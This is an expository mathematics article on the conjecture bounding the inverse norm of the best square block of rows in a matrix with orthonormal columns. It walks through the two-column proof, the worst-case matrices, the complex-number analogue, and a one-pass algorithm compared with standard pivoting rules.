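The conjectured value could not be much lower, as one n × k matrix shows. Its first k − 1 rows are those of the k × k identity matrix, and each of the other n − k + 1 rows is zero except for 1/√(n − k + 1) in the last column. The columns are orthonormal. Any invertible k × k block must contain all the identity rows and one other row, so its inverse has norm √(n − k + 1), which is 63 for n = 4,096 and k = 128. *Subset selection for matrices in spectral norm* (2025) lists this as the best general lower bound known. If the conjecture is true, its bound is therefore almost exact when k is small compared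 with n.

### Reaching the old bound quickly

Other recent work has reduced the computation needed to reach the largest-volume bound, but not the bound itself. *Close to optimal column approximations with a single SVD* (Osinsky, 2023; journal publication 2025) proves that a greedy method attains √(1 + k(n − k)) in a number of operations proportional to nk². The block the method selects may have a volume far below the largest.

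The method starts with the longest row of U and adds one row at a time. At each step it chooses the row that least increases the sum of the squared entries of the block's pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse to rectangular matrices. Once the block is complete, this is the ordinary inverse. The best row is at least as good as a suitable average over all the remaining rows, and the orthonormal columns of U determine that average. After k steps, the sum of squares is at most k(n − k + 1).

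This sum also equals the sum of the squared singular values of the inverse. Each squared singular value is at least 1, because multiplying a vector by a selected block never lengthens it. The k − 1 smaller ones therefore add up to at least k − 1, so the largest is at most k(n − k) + 1, which is the old bound.

In *Computing Strong Rank-Revealing Factorizations for Matrices with Orthonormal Rows*, Damle (2026) recognised that Stewart's selection rule, based on work by Bischof, does the same thing. Damle gives a short proof of the bound, extends it to all the singular values of the block, and adds a randomised version of the rule that can be a hundred times faster with the same guarantee.

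In practice, people usually use column-pivoted QR, which at each step picks the row with the largest component orthogonal to the rows already chosen. It often works well but does much worse in the worst case. One question on the workshop list was whether it satisfies a bound like √(k(n − k + 1)) when the columns are orthonormal. According to an August 2026 update, Chen, Liu, He and Dong constructed a family of matrices that rules out any such bound, even with an extra factor that grows like a power of k.

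### Frobenius-norm bounds that do not grow with n

Some older guarantees avoid the growth with n, but they use a different measure of error, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all of a matrix's entries. Any matrix A has k columns whose closest combinations reproduce A with a Frobenius error at most √(k + 1) times that of the SVD stopped after k terms. Osinsky credits this result to Deshpande and Rademacher, who also showed that the factor cannot be smaller. For the plain skeleton decomposition, the corresponding factor is k + 1. With k = 2, the factors are about 1.73 and 3 for a matrix of any size.

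Earlier methods for finding such columns needed either expensive random sampling or at least k singular value decompositions. Osinsky's method needs one.

These bounds limit the approximation error but do not imply that the inverse norm stays small. The Frobenius norm of the inverse block grows with n, and its bound is √(k(n − k + 1)). They also do not give a spectral-norm bound independent of n. If all the omitted singular values equal σ(k+1), the smallest possible Frobenius error for an n by n matrix is √(n − k) times σ(k+1), which depends on n.

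Osinsky also proves a spectral-norm bound for the plain skeleton decomposition of an n by n matrix:

$$\|A - C\hat A^{-1}R\| \le \sqrt{1 + k(k+2)(n-k)}\;\sigma_{k+1}$$

For k = 2 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 283σ3, whereas multiplying two inverse norms of √n in the previous section gave 10,000σ3 for the same kind of approximation. The bound is smaller because Osinsky chooses columns using the error that remains after approximating the matrix from the chosen rows, while the product bound uses only the chosen rows. So the plain skeleton decomposition already had a better guarantee than the product bound before anyone had proved the conjecture for two columns. The conjecture does help when only rows or only columns are selected, where it lowers the factor for the same k and n from about 141 to 100.

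### The first hard case: four rows and two columns

For n = 4 and k = 2, the largest-volume bound is 2.24, averaging gives 2.18, and the conjectured bound is 2. Nesterenko gave the first proof for this one case in 2023.

The proof works with the determinants of the six possible blocks. Write p₁₂ for the determinant of rows 1 and 2, and so on. The squares of the six determinants add up to 1, and they also satisfy

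$$p_{12}p_{34} - p_{13}p_{24} + p_{14}p_{23} = 0$$

Nesterenko supposes that every block has a smallest singular value of at most 1/2 and asks what the determinants can then be. Rows 1 and 2 are exactly the rows left over when one chooses rows 3 and 4. Because of this, the singular values of the first block are the cosines of two angles, and those of the second are the sines of the same angles. The supposition forces one angle to be at most 30 degrees and the other to be at least 60, which limits the determinants:

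$$4p_{12}^2 + \tfrac{4}{3}\,p_{34}^2 \le 1, \qquad \tfrac{4}{3}\,p_{12}^2 + 4p_{34}^2 \le 1$$

The same limits apply to p₁₃ with p₂₄ and to p₁₄ with p₂₃. After a change of variables, Nesterenko shows that the two equations and six inequalities have solutions only on the boundary of what the inequalities allow. The smallest singular values therefore cannot all be below 1/2, which proves the bound.

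The solutions at the edge are the worst possible matrices. They correspond to 96 planes in four-dimensional space, all symmetric copies of the plane given by the example in the first section.

The proof depends on the unchosen rows forming a 2 by 2 block of their own, which happens only when n = 4. For larger matrices, Nesterenko reports numerical experiments that support the conjecture and suggest that √n cannot be lowered, but does not describe them. Sengupta and Pautov used a different method to cover every n.

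### Complex matrices need a larger bound

The conjecture is about real numbers. With complex entries it already fails for four rows and two columns. In April 2026, Nesterenko found the right replacement for two columns: some block has an inverse norm of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 2 - \frac{2}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.845$$

or about 1.09√n. For n = 4,096 that is 69.6 instead of 64. Whenever n is a multiple of 4, there are matrices with no better block, so the constant cannot be improved. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-5.4 Pro, helped to find the proof of the central lemma.

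A translation into polygons, which Nesterenko had worked out in 2024, shows where the difference comes from. Each row of U corresponds to an arrow whose length is the squared length of the row. Because the columns of U are orthonormal, the arrows add up to zero and their lengths add up to 2. Laid end to end, they form a closed polygon of perimeter 2. For a real matrix the polygon lies in a plane, and for a complex one it lies in three-dimensional space. If w and w′ are the arrows of two rows, the squared smallest singular value of their block is

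$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|w| + |w'| - |w + w'|\right)$$

This is zero when the arrows point the same way and grows as they turn apart. A good pair of rows therefore corresponds to two reasonably long sides that point in clearly different directions. The worst complex matrices have four equal groups of sides, pointing from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, and four directions in a plane cannot be spread out that evenly.

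For n = 4, the tetrahedron gives an inverse norm of 2.18, exactly the value that averaging gave above. The averaging calculation is the same for complex matrices as for real ones, so with four rows it could not have reached 2. A proof of the conjecture has to use the fact that the entries are real.

### What remains open

By the duality, the 2026 proof for k = 2 also settles k = n − 2. According to Sun, the conjecture was still open for all k from 3 to n − 3 in November 2026.

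The smallest open case is a matrix with six rows and three columns, which has 20 blocks. The conjectured upper bound on the inverse norm is √6, about 2.45. The largest-volume bound is √10, about 3.16, and Xu's formula for three columns lowers this to 2.98. A lower bound comes from adding a row and a column to a worst-case matrix with five rows and two columns, with zeros everywhere in the new row and column except for a 1 where they cross. Every invertible block of the resulting matrix has an inverse norm of at least √5, about 2.24, so t(3, 6) lies between 2.24 and 2.98.

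Sun explored the cases with more columns using AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in multi-agent workflows. While working on three columns with Google's Gemini, Sun came across a way of eliminating rows that gave a new proof of the two-column case. The three-column case is still unproved.

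## The proof for matrices with two columns

Sengupta and Pautov proved the conjecture for two columns by showing that U always has a pair of rows I with

$$\sigma_2(U_I) \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

Call such a pair of rows good. The proof is by induction: assuming the theorem for matrices with n − 1 rows, Sengupta and Pautov derive it for matrices with n rows. The chain can start at n = 2, where the only block is U itself and both of its singular values are 1. (Their paper starts higher up. It treats n = 3 as trivial and takes n = 4 from Nesterenko's 2023 proof. But the step from n − 1 to n already works for n = 3, so the theorem does not depend on that earlier proof.)

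Each column contributes 1 to the sum of the squared row lengths, so the sum is 2 and the average is 2/n. Case A covers matrices in which some row has a squared length of at most 1/n, half the average. Case B covers the rest.

### Case A: some row is short

The proof deletes the short row and then corrects for the effect of the deletion. Suppose the short row comes first, and let b be its length, so b² is at most 1/n. We can turn this row into (b, 0) by multiplying U by a 2 by 2 rotation matrix, which keeps the columns orthonormal and does not change the singular values of any block.

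Now delete the row. The second column loses only a zero, so its length is still 1. The columns also stay at right angles, because the deleted row contributed b · 0 = 0 to the sum of products. Only the first column has changed: its squared length is now 1 − b². Multiplying it by

$$t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-b^2}}$$

brings its length back to 1. The result is a matrix with n − 1 rows and two orthonormal columns. By assumption, it has a block whose squared smallest singular value is at least 1/(n − 1).

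The same two rows in the rotated U form a block that differs from this one only in its first column, which is smaller by a factor of t. Applying the original block to a vector is therefore the same as dividing the vector's first entry by t and then applying the rescaled block. Dividing one entry by t shortens a vector by at most a factor of t. The squared smallest singular value of the original block is therefore at least

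$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1}{t^2} = \frac{1-b^2}{n-1} \ge \frac{1-\frac1n}{n-1} = \frac1n$$

The last step holds because 1 − 1/n equals (n − 1)/n. So the two rows are good. If the deleted row were longer than the cut-off allows, this calculation would guarantee less than 1/n.

Here is an example with four rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ \sqrt{1/2} & 0 \\ \sqrt{1/8} & \sqrt{1/2} \\ \sqrt{1/8} & -\sqrt{1/2} \end{pmatrix}$$

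The first row has a squared length of 1/4, so it only just counts as short, and it needs no rotation. Deleting it leaves a first column of squared length 3/4. Multiplying that column by 2/√3 gives the rows (√(2/3), 0), (√(1/6), √(1/2)) and (√(1/6), −√(1/2)). Each of the three 2×2 blocks in this smaller matrix has a squared smallest singular value of 1/3, so the argument gives a lower bound of 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 for the original matrix. Rows 3 and 4 reach exactly 1/4, while row 2 with either of them gives about 0.30.

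The argument for Case A works for any number of columns. With k columns, we rotate the short row to (b, 0, …, 0) and continue in the same way. The hard part of the conjecture is therefore the case where no row is short.

### Case B: turning rows into arrows

Suppose now that every row has a squared length greater than 1/n. Sengupta and Pautov map each row (x, y) to the vector

$$w = (x^2 - y^2,\; 2xy)$$

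These are the arrows that formed the sides of a polygon in the previous section. If a row has length r and makes an angle φ with the horizontal axis, its arrow has length r² and angle 2φ, as in squaring a complex number. Two rows at right angles therefore give arrows in opposite directions. A row and its negative give the same arrow, which is not a problem because changing the sign of a row does not affect the singular values of any block.

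We write w_i for the arrow of row i. The lengths |w_i| add up to 2, and the arrows add up to zero. Their first entries add up to the squared length of the first column minus that of the second, which is 1 − 1 = 0. Their second entries add up to twice the sum of the products of matching entries in the two columns, which is also 0.

The arrows make it easy to see how much a block shrinks a vector. Take a vector of length 1 at angle θ. Multiplying it by row i, which has length r_i and angle φ_i, gives the number r_i cos(θ − φ_i). The double-angle formula for the cosine turns the square of this number into

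$$r_i^2\cos^2(\theta-\varphi_i) = \tfrac12\left(|w_i| + w_i\cdot y\right)$$

where y is the arrow of length 1 at angle 2θ. The dot stands for the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For a block made of rows i and j, the squared length of the output is the sum of two such terms:

$$\tfrac12\left(|w_i| + |w_j| + (w_i+w_j)\cdot y\right)$$

This is smallest when y points in the opposite direction to w_i + w_j. The minimum is the squared smallest singular value, so

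$$\sigma_2^2 = \tfrac12\left(|w_i| + |w_j| - |w_i+w_j|\right)$$

This is Nesterenko's formula from the previous section. It shows that a pair of rows is good exactly when

$$|w_i + w_j| \le |w_i| + |w_j| - \frac2n$$

In Case B the right side is positive, because both arrows are longer than 1/n. One can therefore square both sides without changing the meaning of the inequality. After cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by 2, this leaves

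$$w_i\cdot w_j \le |w_i||w_j| - \frac2n\left(|w_i|+|w_j|\right) + \frac{2}{n^2}$$

The right side is almost a product. Let z_i = |w_i| − 2/n, the amount by which the squared length of row i exceeds the average. Multiplying out z_i z_j gives the right side plus another 2/n². The condition for a good pair becomes

$$w_i\cdot w_j - z_i z_j + \frac{2}{n^2} \le 0$$

Sengupta and Pautov reach the same inequality by a different route, using the polynomial whose roots are the block's squared singular values.

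The proof treats short rows separately because of the squaring step. For example, two rows of zeros form a useless block. They fail the condition before squaring, since 0 is greater than −2/n, but they pass the final condition, because its left side is 0 − 4/n² + 2/n² = −2/n².

### Why the pairs cannot all fail

Collect these numbers in an n by n matrix M with entries

$$M_{ij} = w_i\cdot w_j - z_i z_j + \frac{2}{n^2}$$

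and suppose that no pair of rows is good. Then every entry of M off the diagonal is positive. The diagonal entries are positive in any case, because

$$M_{ii} = |w_i|^2 - \left(|w_i| - \frac2n\right)^2 + \frac{2}{n^2} = \frac4n|w_i| - \frac{2}{n^2}$$

and |w_i| is greater than 1/n. So all the entries of M would be positive. Sengupta and Pautov show that this is impossible by estimating one eigenvalue in two ways.

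For the lower estimate, they remove the constant 2/n² from every entry and work with the matrix G, whose entries are w_i·w_j − z_i z_j. (This G is unrelated to the middle factor of a skeleton decomposition.) Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac4n|w_i| - \frac{4}{n^2}\right) = \frac8n - \frac4n = \frac4n$$

The trace of a matrix always equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of G add up to 4/n.

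At most two of them are positive. To see why, take any vector v with entries v₁ to v_n and compute

$$v^T G v = \left|\sum_i v_i w_i\right|^2 - \left(\sum_i v_i z_i\right)^2$$

G is symmetric, so if it had three positive eigenvalues, this number would be positive for every nonzero combination v of the three corresponding eigenvectors. But some nonzero combination makes the sum of the v_i w_i zero. The arrows lie in a plane, so setting the sum to zero gives two linear equations, one for each coordinate, in the three coefficients of the combination. Such a system always has a nonzero solution. For that v, the first term is zero, so the number cannot be positive.

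The positive eigenvalues of G add up to at least 4/n, because any negative ones only lower the total. There are at most two positive eigenvalues, so the largest, λ, is at least 2/n.

The upper estimate comes from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the oldest part of which dates from 1907. A square matrix with only positive entries has a positive eigenvalue that is larger than the absolute value of every other eigenvalue. This eigenvalue has an eigenvector with only positive entries, and no other eigenvalue does. So any eigenvector with only positive entries must belong to the largest eigenvalue.

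For M, the vector of n ones is such a vector. Each row of G adds up to zero, because the w_j add up to zero and so do the z_j. Each row of M therefore adds up to n × 2/n² = 2/n, so M maps the vector of ones to 2/n times itself. By the theorem, every other eigenvalue of M is smaller than 2/n.

But λ is another eigenvalue of M. To see this, let v be an eigenvector of G for λ. G maps the vector of ones to zero, so that vector is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 0. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so v is at right angles to the vector of ones, which means that its entries add up to zero. M differs from G only by the constant 2/n² in every entry, so Mv = Gv = λv. Therefore λ is less than 2/n, which contradicts the lower estimate that λ is at least 2/n.

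The part of the Perron–Frobenius theorem needed here has a short proof. Let m be the largest entry of v, which is positive because the entries add up to zero and are not all zero. Each entry of Mv is a weighted sum of the entries of v, with positive weights that add up to 2/n. Since some entries of v are smaller than m, each sum is less than (2/n)m. In the position where v has the entry m, the sum equals λm, so λ is less than 2/n.

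So the assumption that every pair fails is wrong, and some entry M_ij is zero or negative. All the diagonal entries are positive, so i and j are different rows. The proof needs this check because a diagonal entry would pair a row with itself, and a block with two identical rows has no inverse. Nesterenko makes the check explicit in an April 2026 version of the argument.

The proof uses the fact that U is real when it counts the positive eigenvalues. For complex matrices, the arrows lie in three-dimensional space, so making the sum of the v_i w_i zero takes three equations, and G can have three positive eigenvalues. Three eigenvalues that add up to 4/n can all equal 4/(3n), which is below 2/n, so there is no contradiction. Nesterenko's proof of the weaker complex bound, √(n/α), also relies on there being at most three eigenvalues of one sign.

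### A matrix with nothing to spare

The four-row example from the first section, for which no pair beats the bound, shows how close the proof comes to failing. With its columns swapped and its rows reordered, it is

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{3/8} & 0 \\ \sqrt{3/8} & 0 \\ \sqrt{1/8} & \sqrt{1/2} \\ \sqrt{1/8} & -\sqrt{1/2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns are still orthonormal. The matrix resembles the Case A example, except that the two rows along the horizontal axis now have equal lengths. The squared row lengths are 3/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 5/8, all greater than 1/4, so the matrix is in Case B.

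The arrows are

$$w_1 = w_2 = \left(\tfrac38, 0\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac38, \tfrac12\right), \quad w_4 = \left(-\tfrac38, -\tfrac12\right)$$

and they add up to zero. With the formula for the smallest singular value, there are only three kinds of pair to check:

| Rows | Sum of the two arrows | Squared smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (3/4, 0) | ½(3/8 + 3/8 − 3/4) = 0 |
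| 1 or 2, with 3 or 4 | (0, ±1/2) | ½(3/8 + 5/8 − 1/2) = 1/4 |
| 3 and 4 | (−3/4, 0) | ½(5/8 + 5/8 − 3/4) = 1/4 |

The arrows thus confirm the earlier result: the best smallest singular value is exactly 1/2, and five of the six pairs reach it.

It is instructive to see what happens to the contradiction here. The z values are −1/8, −1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and the constant 2/n² is 1/8. The matrix M comes out as

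$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry of M for rows 1 and 2, the useless pair, is positive, at 1/4. The entries for the five good pairs are zero, so those pairs satisfy the condition with equality. The eigenvalues of M are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Because M contains zeros, the Perron–Frobenius theorem for positive matrices does not apply, and the largest eigenvalue, 2/n = 1/2, can occur three times.

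The same construction works for every n from 3 up. Take n − 2 copies of the row

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n(n-2)}},\; 0\right)$$

and add the rows (1/√(2n), 1/√2) and (1/√(2n), −1/√2). The columns are again orthonormal, and the best smallest singular value is exactly 1/√n. In the block formed by the last two rows, for instance, the columns are at right angles and have lengths 1/√n and 1, which are the block's singular values.

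### When the bound is exact

Nesterenko determined all the matrices for which no pair does better than √n. This happens exactly when the arrows fall into three groups of identical arrows. If the groups contain p, q and r arrows, so that p + q + r = n, the lengths of the arrows in them must be

$$\frac{1}{2n}+\frac{1}{2p}, \qquad \frac{1}{2n}+\frac{1}{2q}, \qquad \frac{1}{2n}+\frac{1}{2r}$$

Two rows with the same arrow are equal up to sign, so a worst-case matrix has only three different rows up to sign, however large n is.

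In the example above, the groups have sizes 2, 1 and 1. The formula gives 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 for the pair and 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8 for each of the single rows, as it should.

The criterion comes from the case where the proof only just fails to produce a contradiction. If no pair beats the bound in Case B, then M has no negative entries, although it may have zeros. The weighted-sum argument then shows only that λ is at most 2/n, and the lower estimate makes it exactly 2/n. The eigenvalues of G add up to 4/n. At most two are positive and neither exceeds 2/n, so both equal 2/n and the rest are zero. M also has these two eigenvalues, plus the eigenvalue 2/n for the vector of ones.

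So the largest eigenvalue of M occurs three times. For a symmetric matrix without negative entries, this is possible only if the matrix splits, after a reordering of its rows and columns, into separate square blocks with zeros everywhere else. There are three blocks here, one for each copy of the eigenvalue, and each has rank 1. Because every row of M adds up to 2/n, the entries within a block are all equal, and in a block of size p they equal 2/(pn). Setting the diagonal entry equal to this value gives

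$$\frac4n|w_i| - \frac{2}{n^2} = \frac{2}{pn}$$

and solving for |w_i| gives the length in the criterion. The other entries of the block show that its arrows all point in the same direction.

Case A never produces a worst-case matrix. For its bound to be exact, the short row would need a squared length of 1/n, the smaller matrix would have to be a worst case, and the chosen block of that matrix would have to shrink vectors most along the rescaled axis. But a worst-case matrix has three different rows, which form three equally good blocks, and Nesterenko shows that the direction of greatest shrinkage is not the same for all three. So some block loses less when the first column returns to its original size. In the Case A example, the value for rows 3 and 4 was multiplied by the full factor of 3/4 and ended at 1/4, but the value for row 2 with row 3 or 4 ended at 0.30.

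There is a simple picture of the worst cases. Laid end to end, the p arrows of a group form one straight side of length

$$p\left(\frac{1}{2n}+\frac{1}{2p}\right) = \frac12 + \frac{p}{2n}$$

so the whole polygon is a triangle of perimeter 2. Every choice of p, q and r gives such a triangle, since each side is shorter than 1 and therefore shorter than the other two together. For the four-row example, the sides are 3/4, 5/8 and 5/8.

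Nesterenko had conjectured all of this in 2024 as a statement about polygons, including the three groups and their lengths. The inequality follows from Sengupta and Pautov's theorem, and the rest follows from the criterion.

Sun turned the criterion into a recipe for writing down the matrices. Start with the vector

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-p}{2n}},\; \sqrt{\frac{n-q}{2n}},\; \sqrt{\frac{n-r}{2n}}\right)$$

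which has length 1, and choose a 3 by 2 matrix with orthonormal columns at right angles to it. Divide the first row of that matrix by √p and write it down p times, then do the same with the second row and q, and with the third row and r. Apart from reordering rows and changing their signs, this produces every worst-case matrix.

With three rows, the group sizes must be 1, 1 and 1, and all the entries of the starting vector are 1/√3. In the hoop example, if the room is a cube, the hoop is perpendicular to a diagonal of the room and its three shadows are equally thin. With four rows, the sizes must be 2, 1 and 1, so the matrix above is the only worst case for n = 4, up to rotation, the order of the rows and their signs. The number of possibilities grows with n. With 4,096 rows, there are about 1.4 million ways to choose the three group sizes, from nearly equal groups to two single rows and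 4,094 copies of a third.

### What the proof leaves out

The method does not carry over directly to three columns. With two columns, a block consists of two rows, so M has an entry for every possible block. Whether a block is good depends on three rows when there are three columns, so a matrix with one entry for each pair of rows is not enough. The map from rows to arrows in the plane also works only for two columns.

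Even for two columns, the proof does not identify a good pair. It shows that M must have a zero or negative entry somewhere off the diagonal, but not where. Sun points out that one can still check all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A matrix with a million rows has about 500 billion such pairs.

Picking pairs at random can also work badly. In the worst-case matrix, which has 4,094 copies of one row and two rows that appear once each, a pair is good only if it includes at least one of those two. There are 8,189 such pairs among about 8.4 million, so about one random pair in 1,024 is good. Sun's own proof, from November 2026, avoids the search by constructing a good pair directly.

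## Finding the two rows in practice

A matrix with 4,096 rows has 8,386,560 pairs of rows. Checking one pair takes only a few arithmetic operations, so a laptop can check them all in well under a second. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows. At 100 million pairs a second, the search takes about 83 minutes for a million rows and about a year and a half for 100 million rows.

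Sun's proof of November 2026 removes the need for this search. It gives a procedure that reads the rows once, does work proportional to n, and finds a pair that satisfies the √n bound. The proof combines a version of the theorem for weighted rows, a direct argument for three rows, and a way to reduce any number of rows to three.

### A theorem with weights

Give each row u_i of U a positive weight μ_i, so that the weights add up to 1, and divide each row by the square root of its weight:

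$$a_i = \frac{u_i}{\sqrt{\mu_i}}$$

The weighted theorem states that at least one pair of these rescaled rows forms a block with inverse norm at most 1. If all the weights are 1/n, the rescaling multiplies every row by √n, which divides every inverse norm by √n. This special case is the theorem that Sengupta and Pautov proved by contradiction.

A row's weight acts like a number of identical copies of that row. Suppose p rows of U are identical and each has weight 1/n. We can replace them with a single row that is √p times as long and has weight p/n. The columns stay orthonormal, and the rescaled row is the same as before. The weighted theorem also allows fractional numbers of copies, so we can remove rows that are not copies of each other.

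### Three rows

Suppose U has three rows. Up to sign, there is exactly one vector h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) of length 1 at right angles to both columns. Adding it as a third column gives a square matrix whose rows are orthonormal too. For rows i and j and any two numbers α and β, this means

$$|\alpha u_i + \beta u_j|^2 + (\alpha h_i + \beta h_j)^2 = \alpha^2 + \beta^2$$

The rescaled block has an inverse norm of at most 1 if no combination of its two rows is shorter than the vector of coefficients used to form it. With the coefficients α√μ_i and β√μ_j, the combination is αu_i + βu_j, so the requirement is

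$$|\alpha u_i + \beta u_j|^2 \ge \mu_i\alpha^2 + \mu_j\beta^2$$

Substituting the first equation turns this into

$$(\alpha h_i + \beta h_j)^2 \le (1-\mu_i)\alpha^2 + (1-\mu_j)\beta^2$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this holds for every α and β exactly when

$$\rho_i + \rho_j \le 1, \qquad \text{where } \rho_i = \frac{h_i^2}{1-\mu_i}$$

So each row has a single number ρ, and we need two rows whose numbers add up to at most 1. The solution is to leave out the row with the largest ρ. Say this is row 3. Since h has length 1,

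$$(1-\mu_1)\rho_1 + (1-\mu_2)\rho_2 + (1-\mu_3)\rho_3 = 1$$

The weights add up to 1, so 1 − μ₃ equals μ₁ + μ₂. Rearranging gives

$$\rho_1 + \rho_2 = 1 - \mu_1(\rho_3-\rho_1) - \mu_2(\rho_3-\rho_2)$$

Both subtracted terms are nonnegative because ρ₃ is the largest of the three ρ's. Rows 1 and 2 therefore pass the test, which proves the three-row case. They pass with equality only if all three ρ's are equal. With weights p/n, q/n and r/n, this condition reproduces the worst-case matrices in Nesterenko's equality criterion.

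### Going from four rows to three

For longer matrices, Sun removes rows one at a time. Write a rescaled row as (x, y) and form the symmetric table

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} x^2 & xy \\ xy & y^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of U are orthonormal exactly when the tables of all the rows, each multiplied by its weight, add up to the identity matrix.

A symmetric 2 by 2 table contains only three independent numbers, so any four of them are linearly dependent. That is, there are coefficients c₁ to c₄, not all zero, with

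$$c_1S_1 + c_2S_2 + c_3S_3 + c_4S_4 = 0$$

Finding the coefficients means solving three linear equations in four unknowns. Reversing all their signs if they add up to a negative number ensures that at least one is positive.

We now change each of the four weights from μ_i to μ_i − tc_i and increase t from zero. The weighted sum of the tables stays the same. Eventually one of the weights reaches zero, and at that point we can drop its row. The remaining rescaled rows do not change, so the inverse norm of every pair among them stays the same.

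The process may have lowered the total weight below 1 but cannot have raised it. A lower total can only help, because scaling the weights back up to a total of 1 shortens the rescaled rows, and a pair that passes the test with shortened rows passes more easily at full length.

The Case A example from the previous section shows one such step. Its rows are (1/2, 0), (√(1/2), 0), (√(1/8), √(1/2)) and (√(1/8), −√(1/2)). Each has weight 1/4, so rescaling doubles them, and the first two become (1, 0) and (√2, 0). Their tables are zero except in the top-left entry, which is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Twice the first table minus the second is therefore zero, so the coefficients are 2, −1, 0 and 0.

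At t = 1/8 the first weight reaches zero, which removes the short row, and the second has grown to 3/8. The total weight is now 7/8. After we scale the weights back up to a total of 1, the remaining rows have ρ values of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.53, so we leave out either of the last two. This leaves row 2 with either row 3 or row 4, which are the two best pairs in the matrix.

The elimination also works with more columns, but it stops sooner. A symmetric 3 by 3 table contains six independent numbers, so with three columns the elimination can reduce the problem to six rows and no further. The remaining weighted problem includes the smallest open case of the GTZ conjecture. Solving this weighted problem would settle the conjecture for three columns and any number of rows.

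### One pass through the matrix

The algorithm keeps at most three rows in memory, with their current weights. It reads the rows one at a time, skipping rows of zeros, and adds each with weight 1/n. Whenever this makes four rows, it shifts the weights until one row drops out. After the last row, it computes the inverse norm of each possible pair of the remaining rows, at most three pairs, and returns the best pair.

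The weighted tables add up to the identity matrix only once the last row has been read. Eliminations can be done before then because each one leaves the current sum unchanged. After the last row, the three-row argument applies.

For 4,096 rows, the algorithm needs at most 4,093 eliminations and three tests, instead of 8.4 million tests. Its memory use does not depend on n, and it reads each row only once, so it can process a matrix that is too large to hold in memory or whose rows arrive one at a time. It does not always return the best pair in the matrix, because it cannot recover a row it eliminated early.

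The final tests need some care with rounding. Let F be the sum of the squares of a block's four entries and d the absolute value of its determinant. The two singular values have squares that add up to F and a product equal to d, so their sum is √(F + 2d) and their difference is √(F − 2d). One could find the smaller singular value by subtracting these two roots, but for a nearly useless block they are almost equal, and most of the accurate digits cancel. Sun uses the equivalent formula

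$$\|B^{-1}\| = \frac{\sqrt{F+2d}+\sqrt{F-2d}}{2d}$$

which adds the roots instead.

### The rules people already use

Sun compared the algorithm with five established ways of choosing rows. All five work for any number of columns, but the new algorithm handles only two.

The most direct rule is to compute the volume of every block and take the largest. Osinsky and Kozyrev (2026) point out in *Subset selection for matrices by column exchange* that even approximating the largest volume to within a factor that grows exponentially with the number of columns is NP-hard. With two columns the search is feasible but hardly worthwhile, since computing the inverse norm of every pair of rows and choosing the best takes about as long.

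Local volume search, usually called maxvol, swaps rows as long as a swap increases the volume, in practice by some minimum such as 5 percent. A result by Osinsky and Kozyrev shows that this search is short if the starting pair comes from column-pivoted QR. For a matrix with two columns, that pair has at least half the largest possible volume, so with a 5 percent minimum, 14 swaps are enough.

When U has two columns, column-pivoted QR picks the longest row of U, then the row that forms the largest determinant with it. The name refers to columns because the procedure works on the transpose of U. Drmač and Gugercin (2015) proposed this method, which they called Q-DEIM, in *A New Selection Operator for the Discrete Empirical Interpolation Method* for building versions of large simulations that need less computation.

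Bischof–Stewart pivoting also starts with the longest row, but then minimises the sum of the squared entries of the inverse, which for two columns is F/d². The rule therefore favours a large determinant but penalises long rows. Damle's implementation usually takes less than twice as long as the standard library routine for column-pivoted QR. The faster, randomised version draws small batches of rows, with longer rows more likely to be drawn, and accepts a row as soon as it keeps the sum of squares within the limit the guarantee requires, so it can finish without examining most of the rows at every step.

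LU with partial pivoting is the row selection built into ordinary Gaussian elimination. It takes the row whose first entry has the largest absolute value, then the row that forms the largest determinant with that one. Sorensen and Embree used this rule, known in their field as DEIM, for their skeleton decomposition. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the rows of U can change the selection, even though the singular values of every block stay the same. Drmač and Gugercin proposed column-pivoted QR partly because it avoids this problem.

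For two columns, the largest-volume bound is √(2n − 3), which exceeds √n when n ≥ 4. Exact volume maximisation, maxvol without a minimum gain, and Bischof–Stewart pivoting all satisfy this bound. The worst-case bounds for column-pivoted QR and LU grow exponentially with the number of columns.

The greedy rule in column-pivoted QR can miss the hoped-for bound even when no rows are far longer than the rest. Chen, Liu, He and Dong (2026) showed this using a family of matrices with limited row lengths in *Iteris*, which describes an AI system for research in computational mathematics.

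### A matrix on which all five fail

With two columns, a single row of moderate length can mislead all five rules at once. Sun's smallest example has nine rows: one row (2/3, 0), four rows (−0.264, 0.354) and four rows (−0.264, −0.354). The squares in the first column add up to 4/9 + 5/9 = 1, and those in the second to 8 × 1/8 = 1. The products of matching entries cancel, so the columns are orthonormal. There are 36 pairs of rows, of three kinds:

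| Pair | How many | Singular values | Volume | Inverse norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long row and any short row | 8 | 0.73 and 0.32 | 0.236 | 3.10 |
| Two different short rows | 16 | 0.50 and 0.37 | 0.186 | 2.68 |
| Two identical short rows | 12 | 0.62 and 0 | 0 | no inverse |

The theorem guarantees that some pair of rows has an inverse norm of at most √9 = 3. The 16 pairs of different short rows meet this bound, but all five rules select one of the eight pairs that include the long row.

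Column-pivoted QR and Bischof–Stewart pivoting begin with the longest row, and LU begins with the largest first entry. All three therefore choose the long row first, and they never discard a row once they have chosen it. The eight possible partners for that row are equally good, and none of them brings the inverse norm below 3.10.

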